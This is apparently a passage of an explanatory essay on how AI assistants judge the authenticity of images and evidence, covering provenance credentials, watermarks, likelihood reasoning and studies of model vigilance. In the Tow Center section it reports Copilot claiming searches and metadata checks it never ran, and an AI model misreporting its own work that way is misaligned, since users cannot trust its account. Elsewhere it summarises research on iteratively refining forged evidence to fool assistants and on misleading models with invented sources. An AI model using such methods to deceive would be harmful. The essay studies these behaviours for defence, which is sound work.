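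The defence Wan and colleagues propose has the same problem. A second model reads the evidence first and writes a warning, which the main model sees along with the evidence. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's accuracy on the hard claims after three rounds rose from 26% to 64%. But the second model had been told to issue a warning if the evidence implied that the claim was true. Good evidence for a true claim would call for a warning too, and they never tested the defence on true claims.

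### Full Fact's trial

Full Fact tested assistants on claims that were circulating online. From February 2026, when its reporters were about to publish a fact check, they wrote a neutral question of the kind a reader might ask and put it to three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), Grok 4 and ChatGPT 5. They asked again after the article came out. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, which fall into four groups if each entry on Full Fact's list counts once:

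| Error | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a fabricated, edited or fictional scene real | 16 | 3 |
| Giving genuine footage the wrong place, date or event | 10 | 1 |
| Calling genuine footage AI-generated | 1 | 1 |
| Other false statements | 6 | 1 |

In about half of the errors, an assistant wrongly accepted a picture or video as genuine. Most of the errors about place and date also supported a false story, as when Grok mistook a fire in Saudi Arabia for an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv.

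Different models often made the same mistake. Four of the five accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real picture from NASA's Artemis II mission, and three accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window. Checking one assistant's answer against another's could easily have made someone more confident that a fake image was real.

Both cases of genuine footage being called AI-generated involve Gemini 3.1 Pro and the same video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. The second came after Full Fact had published its article. Grok denied two true statements unrelated to images: that the political party Reform UK had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales, and that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York.

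Models often corrected their answers after a fact check was published. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture rejected it once Full Fact's article was online. These models would have done better to say at first that nobody had confirmed the picture. But two Gemini models went on calling the Artemis image real even after a fact check was available.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached the models through an API, the interface that software developers use, and so had not tested the ordinary ChatGPT. It also pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is strong, because a model given only a link may never see the picture, although it should then say so. Not seeing the picture might explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro described an AI-generated image of a political rally as "the back of a bus", while ChatGPT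 called it "the East Lancs car boot sale".

Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that few people use AI through a developer channel. It reported that when it retested the same claims on the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". But Google ran this retest after Full Fact contacted it, when Gemini could presumably find the published fact checks, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered while the claims were new.

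Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. More importantly, fact-checkers mostly choose claims that turn out to be false, and an assistant that called everything fake would do well on those. Suppose an assistant with the error rates from Zhang and Stadie's test judged 100 items. If 95 were fabricated, it would make about two false acceptances and two false dismissals, and would look excellent. If 95 were genuine, it would make about 43 false dismissals. Fact-checkers' lists are closer to the first case, so Full Fact's trial could hardly have revealed a tendency to dismiss genuine evidence, even if the models had one.

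### Photographs were always faked

Habgood-Coote questions the idea that people once had a trustworthy kind of evidence and are now losing it. In the 1860s William Mumler used multiple exposures to make "spirit photographs", which convinced a significant part of the public. After Mumler's trial in 1869, a column in the New York World asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 the French photographer Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government. He photographed the streets after the Commune had fallen, posed actors separately, replaced their heads with those of Communards, and sold the results with dates and lists of the people shown. Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles from the Spanish-American War of 1898.

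Habgood-Coote argues that trust in news photographs came from the profession more than from the camera. In the 1880s American reporters often invented details to add colour, and "fake" was a neutral word for the technique. By the late 1890s journalists had built a professional identity around reporting facts, and the word had become an insult. Newspaper photographers later used it against colleagues who manipulated pictures. A person who believes a news photograph relies on this practice, in which colleagues and editors punish cheating. Habgood-Coote accepts that deepfakes make video less reliable, but considers this a change of degree. Anyone who thinks fakes have made recordings useless as evidence would have to say the same about much of the history of photography.

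Atencia-Linares and Artiga reach a similar conclusion from biology. Animal signals usually stay reliable despite mimics because the sender and receiver often share an interest in accuracy, faking is difficult or requires a lot of resources, or other animals punish cheats. They find the same protections in photography. For example, people who use photographs on Airbnb or eBay generally want them to be accurate, and news organisations punish photographers who manipulate their work.

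The argument that convincing forgeries are expensive and difficult to make has become weaker. Atencia-Linares and Artiga wrote that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, considerable skill and a lot of footage of the target. Habgood-Coote pointed to a clumsy 2022 deepfake of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Image and video generators have since removed most of that expense and skill. Punishment still works, but only on those with something to lose, such as a picture agency whose business would suffer if it distributed a forgery. Someone posting anonymously can start again under another name.

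Better technology is only part of the problem. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that how believable a false image is does not necessarily depend on its technical quality. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, recommends strengthening institutional backstops instead of digital ones. This recommendation fits Habgood-Coote's history of how newspapers became trustworthy.

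### How much doubt is justified

Harris argues that how much doubt a recording deserves depends on how likely convincing fakes are to turn up in its particular setting. That likelihood depends on who is able and motivated to make fakes, and on who is trying to remove them. A video of a politician using a slur deserves more doubt than one of the same politician saying a platitude, although both are equally easy to fake. A recording deserves less doubt if it comes through a channel with a good track record, even if fakes are common elsewhere.

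In the bribery example, Harris's advice amounts to estimating the chance of a fake separately for each recording. That chance might be 0.1% for a picture agency's photograph and 10% for an anonymous clip posted just before an election. Doubting everything until someone authenticates it treats both as if they belonged in the bottom rows of the table. It is easier to defend a narrower policy, under which an assistant should not confirm a recording from its appearance alone when the source is unknown and somebody had a reason to fake it. Most of the errors in Full Fact's trial came from models that confirmed something nobody had verified.

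The same caution applies to calling something fake. Grok was no more justified in calling Netanyahu's café video a deepfake than in vouching for the altered picture of the state dinner. Under a consistent policy of doubt, it would have said in both cases that it did not yet know whether the material was authentic.

Such a policy must also specify what counts as authentication. Wan and colleagues' refiner added the names of broadcasters because such details make a forgery look authentic, so an assistant cannot accept a user's supporting documents at face value. But an assistant that rejects them all will reject genuine ones, as Gemini 3 did with Karpathy's articles. It therefore needs evidence that the user does not control, such as the results of its own search or a provenance record it can check.

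## The case for accepting evidence unless there is a specific reason to doubt it

The opposite policy is to accept evidence by default. Suppose a user shows an assistant a local newspaper's photograph of a flooded street and asks what happened. Nobody has authenticated the photograph, but nothing about it suggests a forgery, so the assistant treats it as genuine and answers the question. People respond to most of what others tell them in roughly the same way, and psychologists have studied why this works as well as it does.

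### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the mental checks by which people decide whom and what to believe. People need these checks because listeners want true information, but speakers want to produce some effect on them, and a falsehood may do that better than the truth.

Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. They compare it to how people walk down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other enough to walk close together, but they keep track of where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive.

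Sperber and colleagues argue that people monitor what they are told all the time, not only when something looks wrong, because someone who wasn't already watching couldn't notice a problem. In their account, a listener provisionally takes a statement as true in order to understand it, checks it at the same time, and believes it if the checks turn up no reason for doubt. An assistant built on this model would always look for signs of fabrication but wouldn't demand proof of authenticity.

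Some checks concern the source. A reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has the information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both depend on the topic and the occasion. For example, Joan may be trustworthy about Japanese prints in general, but less so when she is selling one. Even trained people are bad at telling from an informant's behaviour whether she is lying.

Other checks compare the content of a statement with what the listener already believes. If the two conflict, the right response depends on how reliable each is:

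- A drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner. The source is unreliable, so the listener rejects the report.
- Someone guesses that Gil is in his early twenties, and Gil says he is 29. The source is authoritative and the guess was weak, so the listener corrects the guess.
- Lucy, whom the listener trusts, says Gil must be in his early thirties, and the listener is confident that he is younger. Either the belief about Gil or the trust in Lucy has to give way, and it isn't obvious which.

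Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the theory further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). According to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Mercier's vigilant listener also considers what a speaker would normally say, given their interests and commitments. A statement that goes against those interests can therefore carry extra weight, but only if the speaker really made it. A leaked memo in which a company admits to hiding a defect, for example, is worthless as evidence if a competitor forged it.

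Communication would collapse if listeners rejected too much, just as it would if they believed too much. Sperber and colleagues argue that people won't make the effort to speak or listen unless they expect to benefit. Liars could exploit listeners who believed everything, until listening was no longer worthwhile. Speakers would have no reason to say anything, true or false, if listeners rejected nearly all of it.

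In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues, against Kourken Michaelian, that listeners' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. If Sperber is right, an assistant that doubts everything also weakens the incentive to be honest, because a photographer who keeps the original file and records the time and place would get the same answer as a forger.

### Do people doubt true news too much?

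Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles on experiments in which people rated the accuracy of true and false news. The articles covered 194,438 participants in 40 countries and yielded 303 effect sizes. Pfänder and Altay report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

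Pfänder and Altay found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news, a large effect (d = 1.12). People were also somewhat better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true (d = 0.32), which Pfänder and Altay call a skepticism bias. On a scale from 0 (inaccurate) to 1 (accurate), the average rating before weighting by sample size was 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news, so ratings of true news were slightly further from the right answer (0.40 versus 0.36).

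The bias was 0.23 for headlines alone, about 0.45 with a picture, and about 0.56 with a picture and an introductory sentence, as in a social media post. Politics affected the bias even more than presentation did. People showed no significant bias in either direction about news that suited their own side, but a bias of about 0.58 against news that suited the other side.

However, the result depends on which news the researchers chose. Most experiments used false stories that fact-checkers had already debunked. In three articles, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them, and had people rate them soon afterwards. In those studies, people were worse at telling true from false and leaned toward believing too much. Users who ask an assistant about breaking news are in a similar position, so the meta-analysis is weak evidence that these users start out too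 skeptical.

There is better evidence that general warnings about misinformation make people doubt true claims. Online experiments published in 2024 tested six messages against misinformation on about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw a fact check, tips on media literacy or news coverage of misinformation, each in two versions, and then rated several true and false claims. A control group saw none of the messages.

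In the United States, five of the six messages lowered belief in false claims, but four of the six also lowered belief in true ones. Fact checks that named whoever made the false claim reduced ratings of false claims by 0.35 and of true claims by 0.11. News coverage that described misinformation without putting it in context reduced ratings of false and true claims by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.13. The researchers designed tips on spotting partisan bias to avoid this side effect, but the tips made Americans more skeptical of true claims and did not significantly reduce belief in false ones.

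Only the fact checks made Americans better at telling true claims from false ones. Results in Poland were similar, but in Hong Kong none of the messages had a significant effect. The American effects disappeared within a week. An assistant that reminds users in every conversation that images can be generated would repeat the warning much more often than these experiments did.

### How much ending false acceptance would gain

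Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, used a simulation to compare the value of rejecting false news with the value of accepting true news. They simulated 1,000 people who encounter news over 1,000 time steps, and scored the result:

score = 100 × (share of all items that are true and accepted − share of all items that are false and accepted)

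They assumed that 5% of news is misinformation, and that people accept 60% of true news and 30% of false news. The score is then 100 × (0.95 × 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.30), or 55.5. If people stopped accepting any false news, the score would rise by 1.5 points, to 57. To gain the same 1.5 points from true news, people would have to accept 1.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.6, percentage points more of it. Raising acceptance of true news from 60% to 61.6% would therefore do as much good as ending false acceptance altogether. (Acerbi and colleagues put the figure at one point, but their parameters give 1.6.)

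If 5% of news is misinformation, true items outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. General skepticism is then worthwhile only if it lowers acceptance of false news by more than 19 points for each point it lowers acceptance of true news. The American fact checks that named the culprit reduced belief in false claims only about three times as much as belief in true ones. The comparison is rough because that experiment measured average ratings, not acceptance, but the gap is large.

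The conclusion depends heavily on the share of false items:

| Share of items that are false | Rise in acceptance of true items that equals ending all false acceptance | Fall in false acceptance needed to offset one point less true acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points | 99 points |
| 5% | 1.6 points | 19 points |
| 10% | 3.3 points | 9 points |
| 20% | 7.5 points | 4 points |
| 50% | 30 points | 1 point |

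The 5% figure comes from studies of news consumption in the United States and Europe, most of which counted everything from an unreliable outlet as misinformation. Acerbi and colleagues note that these estimates leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes, which are common sources of the pictures people ask assistants about. Users are also more likely to ask about a picture they already doubt, so the share of fakes among the items they send an assistant could be well above 5%.

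The score also weights every item equally, although one forged video before an election could do more harm than a thousand trivial errors. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a true report can counter any piece of misinformation, so believing the true report does as much good as believing the false one does harm. This holds only if a true report exists and people see it, and an assistant may find no correction in the first hours after a forgery appears. Acerbi and colleagues also cite evidence that most misinformation has little effect on what people do, which is a stronger reply for ordinary false news than for a forgery meant to influence one decision.

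### What counts as a reason for doubt

Under this policy, an assistant should not doubt an item just because it could be fake. Any photograph could be fake, so that possibility doesn't help distinguish fabricated photographs from genuine ones. The prior odds should already account for how common fakes are, and an assistant that also cites this as evidence against a particular photograph counts it twice. To raise its doubt above the prior, the assistant needs a reason specific to the item, meaning an observation that is more likely if the item is fake than if it is genuine.

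There is a specific reason to doubt a picture if it supposedly shows today's news but an older copy exists, if a shop sign in it is in the wrong language for the city in the caption, or if the poster has a history of sharing forgeries. Graininess is a weak reason, because real phone pictures are often grainy, as the photographs of the sleeping National Guard troops were. A shocking subject is also a weak reason when the news regularly includes shocking events.

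The policy still allows strong doubt about a whole category, such as anonymous celebrity endorsements, if fakes are common in it. The policy works best where most items are genuine. In those cases, an assistant can provisionally accept the photograph of the flooded street and change its mind if an older copy turns up.

### Where an assistant differs from a human listener

People often know something about whoever is talking to them. Sperber and colleagues point out that someone who repeatedly misleads the same people may lose their trust, which makes honesty worthwhile in the long run. But an assistant often knows nothing about the user, and the user may know nothing about whoever first posted a picture they share. The assistant may recognize a news agency's name on a screenshot, but anyone can type that name. A liar who fails to convince the assistant can usually open a new conversation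 and try again without losing reputation.

An assistant may also face more organized deception than most people do. A forger can revise evidence over several rounds, as Wan and colleagues did, and have the assistant review each version until one passes. Ordinary vigilance works partly because most speakers don't prepare this carefully.

The third difference makes an assistant too skeptical instead of too trusting. Plausibility checks are only as good as the beliefs behind them, and a model's beliefs about current events go out of date. Gemini 3 treated Karpathy's articles from 2025 much as a listener would treat the drunk's white elephant. But its belief about the date was more like the guess about Gil's age, since a model with old training data should expect to be wrong about it. Sperber and colleagues note that people are generally right to trust what they see or hear for themselves over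 what they remember. An assistant's nearest equivalent to seeing for itself is running a web search, and Gemini accepted the date once it could search.

The human case therefore supports provisional acceptance only for assistants that can judge sources and notice real warning signs, because an assistant that accepted evidence by default without these abilities would be gullible.

### Experiments on vigilance in language models

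Language models can take a speaker's motives into account in simple situations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with people and with a mathematical model of a rational listener. In the mathematical model, a speaker chooses what to say by weighing the listener's reward against the speaker's own:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

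The speaker's benevolence, λ, runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The listener considers why the speaker might have made the recommendation. A selfish seller on a large commission would recommend a product whether or not it was good, so the recommendation is weak evidence of the product's quality.

Wu and colleagues gave models recommendations about finance, property and medicine from speakers whose incentives and closeness to the listener varied. For models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, the influence of each speaker correlated with human judgements at above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reasoning models did worse, at 0.64 to 0.87. But when the models judged products from 300 real sponsored advertisements on YouTube, their judgements correlated with the rational predictions at less than 0.2. Prompting the models to consider intentions and incentives substantially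 improved this correlation.

Models may also underestimate people's bad motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models to rate a whistleblower's motives. The models rated self-interest and intent to harm lower than people did, and duty and concern for others higher. Wu and Shi also found that the signal for bad motives was already weak in the models' internal states, so the ratings did not just reflect politeness. An assistant with this tendency could underestimate a forger's motives, although one whistleblower scenario is a narrow basis for that prediction.

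Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether models could distinguish a user who was correcting them from one who was misleading them. They chose questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong, and had a simulated user argue for a different answer. To calculate d′, they counted a hit when a model gave way to a user who was right, and a false alarm when it gave way to one who was wrong.

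Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did best, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 accepted the user's correction in at least 96% of cases, whether the user was right or wrong. Five of the seven models accepted corrections more readily when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed, and four became worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the models could not look them up.

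Basta and colleagues then instructed three of the models to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama conceded to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate for right users from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also conceded less often to both groups, without getting better at telling them apart. The instruction mostly made the models less likely to change their answers, much as general warnings made people more skeptical.

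The models did better when they had evidence that the user could not fake. In a second test, they worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven never made the change without confirmation, and they acted on at least 98% of confirmed requests. These five included Llama, which had given in to almost any argument in the first test.

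Checking content is a separate problem. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source described a sensible method but reported impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide for a proportion of around 75% in a sample of 2,400. The interval should be about 3.5 points wide. When models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the fault in at least 95% of cases. In the discussion, however, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

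Some models noticed the problem and trusted the source anyway. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" and then advised giving the analysis "significant weight". Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact statistical checks to make. They measured influence on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the dissenting source's number:

| Model | Impossible statistics, before → after the checklist | Valid statistics, before → after the checklist |
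|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley call the result "blanket skepticism" because every model that trusted bad statistics less also trusted good ones less. That description is too harsh for these three models. Opus had barely distinguished good statistics from bad ones, and the checklist widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.22. The other three models did not become more selective in the same way, and a real user could not supply a checklist without already knowing what was wrong.

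In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between what models can recognize and what they act on. Six recent models had to find a safe download, choose a good deal among online listings that included a scam, or pick a code change that fixed a security flaw. Without advice, the models' average success rates ranged from 67% to 74%. Helpful advice from another model raised success by about 20 percentage points, but malicious advice lowered it by about 41. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised actions, the models rated the helpful advice positively on average and the malicious advice negatively.

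Robinson and colleagues therefore built software that makes a model use these ratings. It prompts the model to estimate the value of each advised action and uses Bayesian reasoning to update an estimate of how useful the advisor is. It then compares that estimate with the model's own ability to decide whether to follow the advice. With this software, models given malicious advice performed roughly as well as they did without advice, and models given good advice kept most of its benefit. The method depends on the model being able to judge the advice from the listings, web pages or code in front of it.

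## The case for judging evidence by its origin and not its appearance

Whether an assistant doubts or accepts by default, it still needs to know which evidence should change its position. On a third view, it should rely on where an item came from, not how it looks. Suppose a user asks whether a photograph of a burning refinery is real. The assistant would look for the earliest copy, find out who published it, and check whether anyone else recorded the same fire. If it found the picture in a news agency's archive, it would name the agency. If it found nothing, it would tell the user that it couldn't trace the picture rather than guess from the smoke or the shadows.

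A forger controls how a picture looks, and better generators leave fewer flaws to find, but a forger has much less control over what a picture agency keeps in its archive or what strangers filmed from across the road. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, spoke in October 2026 to the committee that drafts evidence rules for American federal courts. She did not believe that a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Brinsa treats this as a prediction, not a proof. Anderson also works on content provenance, the alternative to detection.

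An assistant that judges evidence by its origin can still examine what the evidence shows. The reporters who authenticated Netanyahu's café video used details in it to find records that a forger would not have controlled.

### Signed credentials

Some files carry a record of their own origin. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of companies and other organisations, and the records go by the name Content Credentials. They work roughly as follows:

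1. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a record of which device or tool made the file, when, and with what changes.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the picture, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
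4. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones. The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record since the signing.
5. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed entry that refers to the earlier one, so the record grows into a history.

A digital signature identifies who vouches for a record. It doesn't prove that the scene is real, because a camera would also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a forgery.

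Credentials are weak because they are metadata, stored alongside the picture and easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and file format changes as things that can remove or break them. A file that has lost its credentials looks the same as one that never had any.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the image or audio itself, so it can survive a screenshot that would remove the metadata, though heavy compression, cropping or editing may still degrade it. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes changes across an image that are too small to see but form a pattern that a matching detector looks for. In audio, the watermark is a signal that people can't hear. A watermark carries less information than credentials, which can give the tool, the date and the edits. It mostly shows that a particular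 company's tools handled the file.

Text needs a different method. A language model picks each word partly at random, and its maker can bias those choices slightly, in a pattern that a detector can find later. Techdirt's *deepfakes* page describes the public argument in August 2026 after Anthropic explained how it watermarks Claude's text, and notes that Google already appeared to do something similar with Gemini. The European Union's AI Act led to both the watermarks and the argument. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU in October 2026.

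Adoption of credentials and watermarks grew quickly during 2026. OpenAI, which had attached credentials to its images since 2024, added SynthID watermarks to images in May and to audio in July. By then Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. Camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting C2PA, so credentials can also support the claim that a photograph is genuine.

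Anyone can now check a file's origin, but each checker covers little more than its maker's own products. OpenAI's public tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs and looks for OpenAI's signals. Gemini can check for SynthID too, but only in content from Google's tools, even though other companies use the same watermark. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026), fact-checkers uploaded a still from the video to OpenAI's tool, which found a SynthID watermark. If they had tried only Gemini, they would have found nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many other image generators have little incentive to mark their output.

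### What the result of a check means

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's watermark or credentials | One of that company's tools made or processed the file | Whether the scene happened, and what the tool changed |
| Valid credentials from a camera | That camera recorded the file, and any later edits are on record | Whether someone staged the scene or wrote a false caption |
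| No signal | The file is somewhat less likely to come from that company's tools | Whether another generator made it, or the signal was lost |
| Credentials missing from a copy of a file that once had them | Someone, or some platform, processed the copy | Whether anyone meant to hide anything |

OpenAI's tool draws no conclusion when it finds no signal because, according to OpenAI's help page, the file may predate the signals, come from an unsupported product, or have lost its metadata or watermark. Still, a missing signal is slight evidence that a picture is genuine, and this evidence is stronger when the checker detects a larger share of fabricated images. Suppose a checker never flags untouched photographs and detects 10% of the fabricated images in circulation. Finding no signal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers a 20% probability of fabrication to 18%. If the checker detected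 60%, the ratio would be 0.4 and the probability would fall to 9%.

Missing credentials are even weaker evidence of whether a photograph is genuine, because many platforms remove metadata from everything people upload. Genuine and forged photographs both usually arrive without it.

An AI watermark on a real photograph is the result most likely to cause a false dismissal. OpenAI says its tool checks whether a file "was processed by OpenAI tools", which would also cover a holiday picture that someone sharpened in ChatGPT. The photograph of Ro Khanna watching football carried an AI watermark because it had been blurred for privacy.

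How strongly a watermark suggests fabrication depends on how often people edit genuine photographs with AI. Suppose that 60% of fabricated images carry a detectable watermark. If 1% of genuine photographs carry one too, finding a watermark has a likelihood ratio of 60, and a 20% probability of fabrication rises to 94%. If people routinely clean up their pictures with AI and 20% of genuine photographs carry a watermark, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 43%, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases.

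An assistant that finds a mark should therefore tell the user that an AI tool handled the file, and then look for an unmarked original. It should also distrust the fine detail, since a sharpening tool may have invented the letters on a number plate. Someone could also exploit the liar's dividend by running a true photograph through an AI editor and circulating the marked copy as apparent proof that the photograph is fake.

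### How well chatbots trace photographs

Since most pictures have no usable signal, an assistant usually has to search for their source. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes how the Tow Center tested this skill in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten genuine, widely published pictures of news events by professional photojournalists. They asked two ChatGPT models (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could find this out fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

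Of 280 queries, 14 (5%) produced the correct place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, but got all three correct only just over a quarter of the time. Every model misidentified at least one of the real photographs as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high misidentified six.

Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the words, which is the main reason they failed. A reverse image search instead turns the picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for the same fingerprint elsewhere. One ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a Moroccan kitchen after the 2023 earthquake for one of a shelled kitchen in Ukraine, as both fit the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen".

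Once a chatbot had misinterpreted an image, it tended to keep that interpretation. A photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia showed Spanish number plates and a person in a "Venice Beach" shirt. Perplexity used the number plates, the architecture and the brown water to identify the right city and date, and then found the photographer. Grok relied on the shirt and, since the other clues were European, placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

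In some answers, the assistant described checks it had never run. Copilot claimed to have extracted metadata from a screenshot that had none and to have run three reverse image searches. It concluded that a picture of the Myanmar earthquake showed Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Users can't tell an invented search from a real one, which is a serious problem for judging evidence by its origin. An assistant should at least link to the copy it found, so that the user can open it.

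The test included no fabricated pictures, so it measured false dismissal but not false acceptance. It also used only ten photographs, and the models date from 2025. But newer models do not seem to have solved the problem, since they also misplaced genuine footage in Full Fact's 2026 trial.

GPT-5's better results suggest giving assistants reliable access to reverse image search. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real search and gave addresses of pages that contained the picture. An assistant that could do this reliably wouldn't need to recognize a kitchen from a description. Visual reasoning would still help with unpublished pictures, where chatbots have done well. Columbia Journalism Review cites an investigation by Bellingcat, an open-source research group, in which several ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at working out where a photograph was taken.

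### "I found no match, so it is fake"

Many of the false dismissals in the Tow Center's test rested on a failed search. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated because its search "did not find this exact image in reputable news outlets or photo agencies". It added that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press if it were real. The picture had appeared in the press, as GPT-5 expected of a real one, but GPT-5 wrongly assumed that its search would have found it.

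The strength of this inference depends on how often the search succeeds with genuine pictures:

likelihood ratio = P(no match | fabricated) ÷ P(no match | genuine)

If the search never finds a fabricated picture in a reputable source, the top of the fraction is 1. If it finds 30% of genuine photographs, it misses 70%, and the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. If it finds 95%, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

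| Share of genuine photographs the search finds | Likelihood ratio of a failed search | Probability of fabrication, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 26% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 95% | 20 | 83% |

The chatbots the Tow Center tested were near the top of this table. They fully identified 5% of the photographs, and GPT-5 fully identified a little over a quarter. These figures only roughly show how often they found a match, because a chatbot can find the right picture and still give the wrong date. But if the true rates are close to these, GPT-5's failed search should barely have changed its assessment.

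The share of pictures that a reverse image search finds also varies with the kind of picture. A good search would find most agency photographs a week after publication, but few pictures of an event from an hour ago, and almost none that a user took of her own flooded kitchen. An assistant can therefore go wrong by applying even an accurate average success rate to a private snapshot.

Human fact-checkers also treat a missing source as evidence, and sometimes they are right to. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, examined a picture of soldiers holding Maduro in a bloody shirt, and treated its absence from credible outlets as evidence against it. That was reasonable because the capture was one of the most heavily reported events of the year and had happened eleven days earlier. Dirga also noted that a soldier was missing a finger and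 that Maduro had blood on his shirt but none on his body.

Dirga reached firmer conclusions about other pictures in the same article by finding where they came from instead of arguing from an absence. Google's detector showed that Google's own tools had made one of them. Another came from an Instagram user who describes himself as an AI professional. To make a third, someone had put Maduro's head onto a 2022 photograph of a Ukrainian politician's arrest.

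Finding no copy of a picture can even be evidence that it is genuine, because popular forgeries spread widely and fact-checkers publish copies of them. Suppose a search for copies anywhere finds them for half of all fabricated pictures and 30% of genuine ones. If the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio for fabrication is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.7, so the picture is slightly more likely to be genuine than before.

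When a search does find corroborating sources, an assistant may multiply their likelihood ratios only if the sources are independent of each other. Ten accounts that post the same file count as one piece of evidence, since they may all have copied it from one forger. Two videos of the same fire from different streets are much stronger evidence, because a forger would have had to make both and keep them consistent.

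### How American courts divide the burden of proof

Courts have dealt with doubtful evidence for much longer than AI assistants have. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from someone who witnessed the recorded events is usually enough. The judge then lets the jury see the recording and decide whether to believe it.

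Authentication rules assume, without saying so, that judges and jurors can distinguish genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work, according to Wang, Cerrone and Sevier (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026).

Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a possible addition, Rule 901(c), which would work in two steps:

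1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, in whole or in part, must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did.
2. If the party manages this, the side offering the item must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

Under this draft, simply calling a video a deepfake would have no effect. But if there were good reason to think the video was fabricated, an ordinary witness's word would not usually be enough to show it was genuine, because a witness can sincerely vouch for a convincing fake.

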